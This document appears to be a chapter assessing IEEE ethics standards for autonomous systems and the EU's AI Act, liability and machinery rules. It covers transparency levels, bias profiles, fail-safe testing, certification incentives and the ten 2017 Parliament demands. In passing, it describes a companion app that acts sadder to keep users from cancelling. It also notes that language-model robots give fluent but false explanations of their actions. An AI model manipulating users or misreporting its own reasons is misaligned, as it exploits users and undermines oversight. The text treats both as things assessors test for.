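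The register is more useful as evidence against a company than as evidence that the company is ethical. The competitor's register records its 90 per cent threshold and the signed ranking that led to it. A city buying 200 care robots could ask to see the registers before choosing a supplier, and reject this company. It could also set its own minimum in the contract, such as a shutter that closes in all 3,000 staged washes, and have an independent assessor repeat the test.

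## What can an assessor check under the other IEEE standards?

An assessor can check most under IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, because it divides transparency into features that a system either has or lacks, such as a data recorder. The standards on bias, fail-safe design and imitated empathy deal more with methods, guidance and records. A company can claim to follow any of them without an outside check, so the IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a scheme in which an assessor examines the product.

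The IEEE puts the year of approval after the number of a finished document and a P before the number of a document that volunteers are still drafting. The IEEE Standards Association lists these projects and standards, and most have their own status page.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency | Active, published March 2022 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Active, published January 2025 |
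| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Active, published July 2024 |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Imitated empathy | Active, published June 2024 |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Imitated empathy in AI companions and assistants | Active, approved February 2026 |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Buying AI | Published May 2025 |
| P7999 | Ethics oversight inside organisations | Project approved September 2024, not yet a standard |

### IEEE 7001: transparent to whom?

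Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, but they complain that each set has its own vague definition of it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, chaired the group that wrote the standard. The paper describes the draft as it stood about five months before the IEEE approved it, so some details may differ in the final text. That text is free to download, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). The standard applies to software as well as robots, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives driverless vehicles, care robots, medical diagnosis systems and chatbots as examples.

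Under the draft, information makes a system transparent if it is honest, bears on the causes of what the system did, and takes a form that the recipient can understand. Since a child and a crash investigator understand different things, the standard has separate requirements for five groups:

- **Users** need to learn what the system does and why, so that they can predict its behaviour.
- **The general public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and, at higher levels, what data it collects about them.
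- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and, for a system that learns, details of its training data.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened and, ideally, of how the system reached its decisions.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need all this and evidence about the company, such as its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks.

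For each group, the scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield's group wrote level 1 to match what well-designed systems already had or could easily add. The higher levels were progressively harder to meet, and some required techniques that researchers were still developing.

These are the levels for users, in the abbreviated version that Winfield and colleagues give for robots. The tests are illustrations.

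| Level | What the robot must offer its users | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Stage ten of the situations and compare |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Run the same situations in the simulation and with the robot |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | Remove the cause that the robot gave and see whether it behaves differently |
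| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if ...?" | Ask, then stage the situation |

The draft left level 5 undefined for users. These levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer a simulation instead of an ordinary manual. An assessor should therefore list every level the robot meets, not just the highest.

According to Winfield and colleagues, the assessor only has to decide whether each feature is "demonstrably present". To pass level 3 under the draft's definition of transparency, a robot's answer must be honest and include something about the causes of the particular action. A false explanation therefore fails, as does the answer Marc Böhlen imagined, in which the robot says it did what its programmers told it to do.

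In 2021 levels 3 and 4, at which a robot explains what it did and predicts what it would do, were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A robot connected to a large language model can now do both fluently, but a fluent explanation may be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers found with Claude. Testing whether the robot's answers are honest has therefore become harder than testing whether it can give them. Suppose a cleaning robot says it stopped because a cat was in its way. The assessor can take the cat away and send the robot down the same corridor several times. If it keeps stopping at the same spot, the cat was probably not the reason. Level 4 is easier to verify because the assessor can compare the robot's prediction directly with what it does.

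The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. The right-hand column of the table below gives invented findings for a case in which the cleaning robot has knocked over a hospital patient.

| Level | What the robot must have | What an investigator might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records its surroundings before and during an accident | The patient stepped out of a doorway |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements | The sensor detected something 40 cm ahead, but the wheels kept turning |
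| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also contains high-level decisions | The robot had decided to pick up an object |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It had mistaken her slipper for litter |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | They can replay the mistake step by step |

The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why. This is roughly the difference between levels 2 and 4 on the IEEE's scale. The black box that the European Parliament wanted in 2017 would also need level 4. The scale has the advantage that a manufacturer who cannot yet log reasons can still earn credit for a good log of events.

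### Scoring a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to two fictional products. One, RoboTED, is a teddy bear that can shuffle and crawl and has cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot. The other is a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. They assess the bear as an existing product but use the draft to specify the vacuuming robot before its design begins.

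| Group | RoboTED's score | Levels specified for the cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED, a robot teddy bear, meets levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide for parents and children. It scores 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. For certifiers, the maker can show that the bear meets the European safety standard for electric toys and explain how it was validated. Its score for lawyers is based on an ethical risk assessment that they can read.

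That risk assessment also changed the bear's score. It found that the original design had no data log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The team assumed that the maker had since added one. Without a log, the bear could not have reached level 2 for investigators.

The scores are of little help in deciding whether to buy the bear. The risk assessment also found that a child might become addicted to RoboTED or believe that it cares for him. The manual warns parents about both risks, which earns credit for transparency, but the child most likely to be deceived can't read it. A company could raise the bear's score without reducing either risk.

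The cleaner's specification is useful because it also gives reasons for leaving features out. The robot has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, so it doesn't need to answer questions. It doesn't learn, so its log need not contain reasons. An assessor can challenge these explanations. For example, if the company later adds software that learns, its reason for stopping at level 3 no longer applies.

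The cleaner's specification includes level 3 for investigators, for which the draft requires a log in an existing standard format. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard existed for robots in general, so on a strict reading the cleaner's engineers could not yet meet the specification.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups, so a robot could comply by providing only a decent manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to call such a system "compliant" without giving its score for each group. They leave the choice of adequate levels to an ethical risk assessment and expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones.

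More transparency can also do harm. RoboTED's log raises the same privacy problem as the Parliament's black box, and details that help a certifier may also help a hacker. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. So a company shouldn't aim for the highest score in every row.

Winfield's group deliberately wrote general requirements, hoping others would develop more precise versions for fields such as healthcare and driverless vehicles. The IEEE Standards Association lists no active projects for the group, so an assessor still has to work out what a general requirement means for a particular machine.

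### IEEE 7003: a record of decisions about bias

IEEE 7003 describes processes for dealing with bias when creating algorithms. Its central document is the "bias profile". *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes this profile as a record of every consideration about bias during a system's life. A company following the standard identifies the people who influence the system and those it affects, assesses the risks to different groups, and checks whether its data represent them well enough. After release, it monitors whether the data or the patterns in them have changed.

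According to the IEEE Standards Association, a company should reduce harmful bias but optimise "productive bias", which guides a system's recommendations. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for instance, should treat chest pain as more urgent in a 70-year-old than in a 20-year-old, but it should not rank a patient lower because she speaks little English.

The bias profile is the easiest requirement to verify. Suppose the developers of the emergency software left out all records with notes in a foreign language. An assessor who discovers this can look for the decision in the profile and check whether the developers considered which patients it might harm and what they did about it. If the decision isn't in the profile, the developers have not followed the process.

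The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025) also covers the choice of data for testing and the limits within which a system has been validated. An assessor can check whether the system is used within those limits. For example, if the developers tested the software only on adults, the assessor can ask whether the hospital uses it for children.

An assessor can also measure the bias, but then has to decide how much is acceptable. Suppose that, among critically ill patients, the software ranks 6 of 300 English speakers (2 per cent) and 5 of 50 who speak little English (10 per cent) too low. If it were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least this large to the disadvantage of the smaller group would arise by chance only about once in 90 such tests, so the developers have good reason to investigate. But the summaries by the IEEE and DLA Piper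 describe processes and records and give no maximum gap between groups. As with IEEE 7000, an organisation can keep careful records of a poor decision.

### IEEE 7009: what happens when the machine breaks?

IEEE 7009 gives engineers methods and tools for developing the kind of fail-safe that *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), it is also meant to help users and regulators.

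StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes the original plan for IEEE 7009, which included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails. Systems would be rated on a scale from weak to strong, with instructions for improving a poor result. The IEEE's summary of the published standard does not mention the scale, so a buyer should not assume that a product built to IEEE 7009 comes with a grade.

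An assessor can at least verify that the fail-safe exists and works. For a delivery robot, the assessor might cover its camera, cut its network connection and disconnect a wheel sensor, each time while the robot is moving. Defining a safe result is harder. A robot that stops when it loses its camera is fairly safe on a pavement but not in the middle of a road, where moving slowly to the kerb would be safer. The assessor therefore has to cause the same fault in several places, and the designer should have specified the safe state for each place beforehand.

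The assessor should also ask how the robot detects its own failures. A covered camera is an obvious fault, but a dirty lens may hide a cyclist without the software detecting anything wrong with the pictures. A fail-safe that relies on the robot detecting the fault won't help then, which is one reason to add a separate sensor.

### IEEE 7014: machines that seem to feel

IEEE 7014 covers systems that recognise, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Clear examples would be a companion robot that tells a lonely widower it missed him and software that shows a sales team which callers sound anxious. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE P7014 Working Group*, the standard is meant to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

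The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (2024) describes its content as guidance and actions for developing, deploying or decommissioning systems that emulate empathy. Decommissioning is easy to overlook, but some users may grieve when a company switches off a companion app. An assessor could, for example, check whether the company has a written plan for withdrawing the product, and whether the plan states how much notice users would get, what would happen to their conversations, and who would contact the users most likely to suffer.

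Exploitation of users is harder to assess. An assessor could test whether a companion acts sadder when a user tries to cancel a subscription, and if it did, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. A companion that is always equally affectionate is harder to judge, because its affection may both comfort users and keep them paying.

In February 2026 the IEEE approved IEEE 7014.1, an extension for general-purpose AI. The IEEE Standards Association says it covers products marketed as empathic partners, companions, co-pilots, agents or assistants. Companies sell most chatbots as assistants, so this includes much of the market. But people can become attached to a chatbot that nobody advertised as a partner, so an assessor should look at how people use the product as well as how the company describes it. Like IEEE 7010, the extension is only a recommended practice.

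### Writing a standard into a public contract

Public bodies are large customers, so the standards they write into their contracts can affect many suppliers. IEEE 3119 sets out a process for government bodies buying AI or automated decision systems. According to IEEE (2025), it builds on *Ethically Aligned Design* and aims to help purchasers serve the public interest. Waters, who chaired the working group, and Miller argue that governments have an unfulfilled duty to the public when they buy high-risk systems, because automated decisions can change people's lives and leave them with no remedy.

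Their account of the draft has five processes, and the final version has six. The IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* names "solicitation preparation", the work before a purchaser invites bids, as the addition. A city that wants 30 cleaning robots for its care homes might apply the six processes as follows:

1. **Problem definition.** The city finds out what is wrong with the present cleaning and whether robots would help.
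2. **Solicitation preparation.** It decides which features to demand and how it will test them.
3. **Vendor evaluation.** It examines the companies, for example by asking for their ethical risk assessments.
4. **Solution evaluation.** It tests the robots themselves, preferably in a care home.
5. **Contract negotiation.** It makes the required features part of the contract and agrees on penalties.
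6. **Contract monitoring.** It repeats the tests after software updates.

An assessor who applies IEEE 3119 examines the city rather than the robot. The simplest check is to ask for the city's contract monitoring records. If the robots have had four software updates and the city has tested none of them, it has neglected contract monitoring, the last process in the standard.

If the city's contract requires a robot that is "compliant with IEEE 7001", a supplier could argue that a manual is enough. A better clause would require level 2 for accident investigators and oblige the supplier to hand over the log within five working days of an accident. The city could then test the log before paying and claim damages if the supplier withheld it.

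Governments have used their purchasing power for social ends before. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) lists supporting minority-owned businesses, overseeing surveillance and encouraging sustainability as examples. A single town may still have too little money to persuade a large AI company to change its terms, but towns can reduce this problem by acting together. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the GovAI Coalition, led by the city of San José, in which more than 150 American public agencies have cooperated. The coalition has published standard contract clauses and a fact sheet for vendors to disclose technical details of their systems.

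In September 2025, Royall (2025) reported in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that most government purchases of AI still lacked test results, safety disclosures and the origins of training data. This shows that few purchasers were already asking for the information an assessor needs. IEEE 3119 had appeared only four months earlier, so the finding isn't evidence that the standard failed.

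The standard is 177 pages long and, unlike IEEE 7001, 7003 and 7014, it is not free. A European shop sells the electronic version for about €167. That price is trivial for a city spending millions, but the time needed to apply the standard may put off a small council that wants to buy one chatbot.

### P7999: who watches the developers?

Everything described so far depends on somebody inside the company or public body doing the work properly. According to the IEEE Standards Association, the proposed P7999 standard would provide a framework for deciding who is qualified to oversee AI ethics and for certifying organisations that develop AI. It would also set out good practice for including ethics oversight in projects of any size.

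The group planned to draft the main standard first, followed by two related standards that would fill in the details. P7999.1 would define how to qualify individuals, who might specialise in fields such as large language models or driverless cars. P7999.2 would define how to certify that an organisation's procedures make oversight effective at every stage of a system's life, including after its sale. The volunteer who proposed the series told IEEE's newsletter that one motive was the "churn" of people working in AI ethics.

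Unlike the licences that Brent Mittelstadt proposed for developers of high-risk systems, the qualification would not be required for anyone to work. An assessor could check whether the head of ethics oversight held it, but would learn more by checking whether this person has ever been able to delay a product. Even a well-qualified ethicist gives the public little protection if managers can ignore or dismiss them.

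### CertifAIEd and the children's certificate

CertifAIEd is the IEEE's certification scheme for the ethics of AI systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists four areas of assessment:

- **Transparency** concerns clear and explainable choices in a system's design and operation.
- **Accountability** concerns who answers for the system and its results.
- **Algorithmic bias** concerns unfair differences in how the system treats people.
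- **Privacy** concerns how the system handles personal information.

Individuals can earn a professional certificate, and organisations can seek certification for their systems. The IEEE promotes the result as "the global mark of ethical and trustworthy AI", which is a large claim because the assessment covers only four areas. These do not include, for example, physical safety or the effect on users' well-being that IEEE 7010 measures. It is unclear how many products hold the mark.

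In October 2026 the IEEE awarded the first product certificate in the scheme's branch for children's AI. IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) presents this branch as a way to make such products ethically designed, independently tested and continually accountable. It is open to smart toys, online games, learning apps and tutoring systems. The full Chinese-language announcement, 中央社's *針對兒童的負責任AI* (2026), describes three kinds of requirement.

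The company must build privacy protection, limits on unsuitable content and safeguards for children's rights into the product from the start of development. An assessor certified by the IEEE then evaluates the finished product before the company receives the certificate. Afterwards, the company must keep showing that it meets the requirements as the product changes. This is particularly important for AI because an update to the underlying model can suddenly change how a toy talks to a child.

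The children's scheme draws on IEEE 7000 and IEEE 2089. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* describes IEEE 2089 as a set of processes for making digital services age-appropriate for children. The assessors come from a worldwide network of independent laboratories and specialists.

The first certified product is d-AI-logue, an educational platform from Demokritos, Greece's national scientific research centre. It uses the Socratic method, asking students guiding questions instead of giving them the answers. According to the Central News Agency (中央社), the certificate should help build trust as the platform expands into classroom pilots and education programmes. The certificate is not yet evidence that students learn more with the platform or come to no harm over several years.

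### Does certification only reward those who would pass anyway?

A voluntary certificate costs a company money, if only in staff time, so critics can argue that the companies that apply are mostly those that would pass without changing much. The dangerous products stay out of the scheme and remain on sale. A calculation with invented figures shows why this might happen:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
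|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from having the mark | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost of the assessment | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Cost of changes needed to pass | €10,000 | €150,000 |
| Gain or loss from applying | **+€50,000** | **−€90,000** |

Only the careful company applies, and certification leads it to make just €10,000 worth of improvements to its product. The careless company, whose product needs far more work, makes no changes.

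The first children's certificate fits this pattern. Demokritos, a public research centre, has less commercial reason to cut corners than a toy company. Georgios Petasis, the coordinator of d-AI-logue, said the centre sought the certificate because it considered independent verification essential. An organisation with that attitude would probably have built its product fairly carefully anyway. But this is a single example from the start of a scheme, and first applicants are often unusually keen.

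Defenders can reply that a certificate is useful even if it changes no product. Parents can't inspect a chatbot inside a teddy bear, and a reliable mark helps them find the better ones. This argument is sound as long as the mark is hard to get. But the lack of a mark proves little, because a small company with an excellent product might expect only €30,000 in extra profit from certification and lose €20,000 overall by applying.

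The incentive changes when an important customer insists on the mark. Suppose a city will buy only certified products, and the contract would bring the careless company €500,000 in profit before the €190,000 cost of the assessment and the necessary changes. The company would still gain €310,000, so it would have a reason to improve its product. Certification would then affect the companies that need it most, although the scheme would still be voluntary. Royall's findings suggest that few governments were buying AI this way in 2025.

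The IEEE could help settle the dispute by publishing how many applicants fail and what those who passed had to change first.

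## Which of the Parliament's ethical demands became law?

Seven of the ten main demands that the European Parliament made in 2017 have a counterpart in the AI Act, though usually a narrower one. The other three demands, for compulsory insurance, licences and electronic persons, have none. Of the counterparts that affect how engineers design a system, only the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is fully in force in December 2026. The rules on stop functions and logs start in December 2027 or August 2028, and the Commission still has to write the equivalent rules for factory robots and other machinery.

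### From guidelines to a bill

The Commission sought expert advice instead of proposing the robotics directive. In June 2018 it appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three match principles in the Parliament's Charter on Robotics, which has beneficence instead of explicability. The group turned the four principles into seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

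Companies were free to ignore the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that the final text had replaced the "red lines" he had helped to draft with "critical concerns". But two of those concerns became law. The AI Act bans social scoring and requires companies to disclose AI that people might mistake for a human.

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament again asked the Commission for legislation, and this time it attached two complete drafts. Members supported a draft regulation on the ethics of AI and robotics by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and a draft on liability by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

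The draft on ethics set out principles for all AI and stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending and medical treatment. It would have required that people be able to regain full control of a high-risk system, if necessary by halting it. A national authority would have assessed each high-risk system and issued a "European certificate of ethical compliance" if it passed. Makers of other systems could also have applied for the certificate.

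Certification by national authorities would have given the public an outside check on every high-risk system, which the Charter on Robotics did not provide. But the draft also covered social responsibility, gender equality and environmental sustainability, which are harder to assess. An authority can test whether a system halts on command, but it would have struggled to certify that recruitment software was socially responsible, and two national authorities could easily have disagreed.

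The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and cited the Parliament's requests among its reasons. It adopted the idea of strict duties for high-risk uses, including human oversight and record-keeping, but not the certificate. Under the proposal, makers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products would check their own compliance. For AI that was not high-risk, the Commission relied mainly on voluntary codes of conduct, plus a few disclosure duties.

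### General principles for all AI

The Parliament tried to restore the wider coverage in June 2023, when it adopted its amendments to the proposal by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were all but accountability from the expert group's seven requirements. The article would have changed little for high-risk systems, because a company that met the law's detailed requirements for them would also have satisfied the principles.

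Article 4a would have mattered more for products such as a companion app that flatters lonely adults to keep them talking. The AI Act requires such an app to disclose that it is AI and bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but it has few other rules for the app's design. Article 4a would also have required the developer to try to protect users' agency and well-being.

Article 4a was dropped during negotiations with the Council. The final Act lists all seven of the expert group's principles in a recital, describes them there as non-binding, and encourages companies to use them in voluntary codes. Opponents of a binding article had a reasonable argument, because no developer can know when it has done enough for "social and environmental well-being". That is a good reason not to fine companies for falling short of a principle, but a weaker reason not to make them record what they tried,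 since an authority could have checked those records.

The Parliament had more success with specific rights and duties. Its amendments included a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which the Commission had not proposed and which is now Article 86. The stop button was already in the Commission's text, but the Parliament added that the system must halt in a safe state.

### The ten demands and their results

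The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system at work.

| Demand in 2017 | Nearest legal provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop function | AI Act, Article 14: people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; older EU law already requires emergency stops on most machinery |
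| Decision logs | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19: high-risk systems record events automatically, and providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Starts on the same two dates |
| Disclosure that one is dealing with a machine | AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of decisions | AI Act, Article 86, for most listed high-risk uses; data protection law for fully automated decisions | AI Act: in practice from 2 December 2027; data protection law: in force |
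| Registration of advanced robots | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71: a database of high-risk uses, not of robots | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| Ethics approval before real-world tests | AI Act, Article 60: approval by a market surveillance authority | In practice from 2 December 2027; no general duty to consult an ethics committee |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | None for robots in general | No EU law |
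| EU agency for robotics and AI | AI Act, Article 64: the AI Office, a department of the Commission | At work since 2024 |
| Licences for designers and users | None as such, though some of their duties reappear in the AI Act | No EU law |
| Electronic persons | None | The Parliament rejected legal personality for AI in 2020 |

The articles on explanation, registration and real-world tests formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later. A demand for an explanation under Article 86 would therefore probably fail today.

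Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stop it and to disregard, override or reverse its output, as far as this is "appropriate and proportionate". This partly keeps the Charter's idea of reversibility but does not require it of every robot. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

The AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. These logs need not contain the logic behind decisions, which the European Parliament wanted a black box to record. On IEEE 7001's scale for accident investigators, they are closer to level 2, a time-stamped log, than to level 4, which includes reasons. The law is less ambitious than the Parliament's proposal, but engineers can comply with it.

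The AI Act's disclosure rule goes further than the Parliament's 2017 demand because it covers chatbots as well as physical robots. Providers must design their systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

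The Parliament wanted people always to be able to understand an AI system's computations, but Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to explain only the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A bank that refuses a loan could do this without understanding every calculation in a neural network. This requirement applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

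The EU registration database will list AI systems by use, so it will include recruitment software but not a toy with a high-risk AI component. Under the Digital Omnibus, providers must still register a system in a listed high-risk area even if they consider it exempt, though with fewer details than before. This keeps a useful check on companies that decide their own product is harmless.

The designers' licence would have required a positive opinion from a research ethics committee before tests. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, a provider instead submits a test plan to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks product safety. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may generally go ahead. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Ethics committees keep any role other laws give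 them, for instance in medical research.

In 2017 the Parliament also asked for uniform EU criteria for choosing places where companies may test robots. The Digital Omnibus now lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, vehicles and certain other products. Each country that does so must write its own framework, with some common elements, so the conditions may still differ between countries.

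The AI Office has more power than the advisory agency the Parliament asked for. It supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and, under the Digital Omnibus, most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can carry out inspections, impose fines and publish its decisions. But it lacks an agency's independence because it belongs to the Commission, and national authorities supervise most robots.

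Some of the duties in the designers' licence became law, including privacy by design, which EU data protection law requires. The users' licence had less influence. The AI Act imposes duties on deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI privately. A care home therefore has duties under the Act when it uses a high-risk robot, but a family using the same robot at home does not.

### Who pays for the damage?

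The Parliament changed its position on liability between 2017 and 2020. In its 2020 resolution, it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. This reasoning was close to the critics' argument against electronic persons. The attached draft regulation instead proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The Parliament also opposed a publicly financed EU compensation fund.

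The draft would have limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Ten people injured in one accident would have had to share the €2 million. The cap on compensation for death or injury is hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution, in which the European Parliament insisted that, except in cases of property damage, victims should not receive less merely because a machine had harmed them.

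The Commission never proposed compulsory insurance for AI. In September 2022 it proposed two directives. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

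The new Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in software, including AI, as well as in physical products, and sets no upper limit on compensation.

The new directive would help the cyclist whom the delivery robot knocked down after learning to cut across corners:

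- A court judging whether the robot was defective must consider the effects of its ability to learn.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from software or updates under its control, even after the sale.
- If the cyclist presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
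- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The directive does much less for the owner of the €2 million of stock that burned in the warehouse fire. Only human beings can claim under it, and it excludes property used solely for business. The owner would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The AI Liability Directive would have made a negligence case easier to prove. Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, the owner could have recovered up to €1 million if the robot counted as high-risk.

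Compulsory insurance would also protect victims when a strictly liable manufacturer is bankrupt, a risk that the new directive leaves largely unaddressed. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to. The EU's motor insurance rules already cover this risk for cars, but someone injured by an uninsured company's cleaning robot has no comparable guarantee.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

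The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

According to the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the regulation on 29 June, and the act is dated 8 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports its publication on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. That date may reflect the political agreement between the two institutions, because the Council had promised on 13 May to accept the text, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

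The Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. A provider would have had to redesign its product without knowing how anyone would assess it, and then perhaps redesign it again once the standards appeared.

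The delay also means that people harmed by a faulty system in 2027 will lack the protection that the legislature had promised them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects for the opposite reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive burden in 2027 and 2028. The postponement can be defended against both objections if the authorities use the time to prepare, but a second delay would be much harder to justify.

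The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies, however, now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

### Why machinery left the high-risk regime

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, must follow the Act's high-risk requirements directly if the AI in their product counts as high-risk. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the laws for those products. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

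The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

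Supporters of the move wanted to spare manufacturers overlapping rules. A robot maker already has to assess risks and compile technical documentation under machinery law, and would have had to satisfy the AI Act as well. The two laws also define "safety component" differently. In machinery law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines it as a component that a company sells separately, while the AI Act's definition also covers a component built into the machine.

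Trade unions think the move endangers workers. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), speaking for the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to brake. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They also argue that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. A recital in the Omnibus supports this by listing provisions that let companies combine the two sets of paperwork.

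The Machinery Regulation has rules for "self-evolving behaviour", its term for a certain kind of machine learning, so their claim that it has "no equivalent AI-specific obligations" is too strong. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists two categories that an outside body must assess: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with built-in systems that have such behaviour and perform safety functions.

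The regulation's Annex III adds design requirements for self-evolving machines. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement. Its software must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The log would address part of the unions' forklift example, and it comes closer to the Parliament's black box than the AI Act's rule on logs does. But it exists to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the driver and the safety representative have no right to see it.

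The unions are right that important protections are missing. For example, the AI Act has requirements for the quality of training data, but the Machinery Regulation does not require training data to represent the people who will be near the machine. If the forklift's developers used only pictures of people standing up, the brake may fail to recognise someone kneeling to pick up a parcel, although an outside assessor might discover this in a test.

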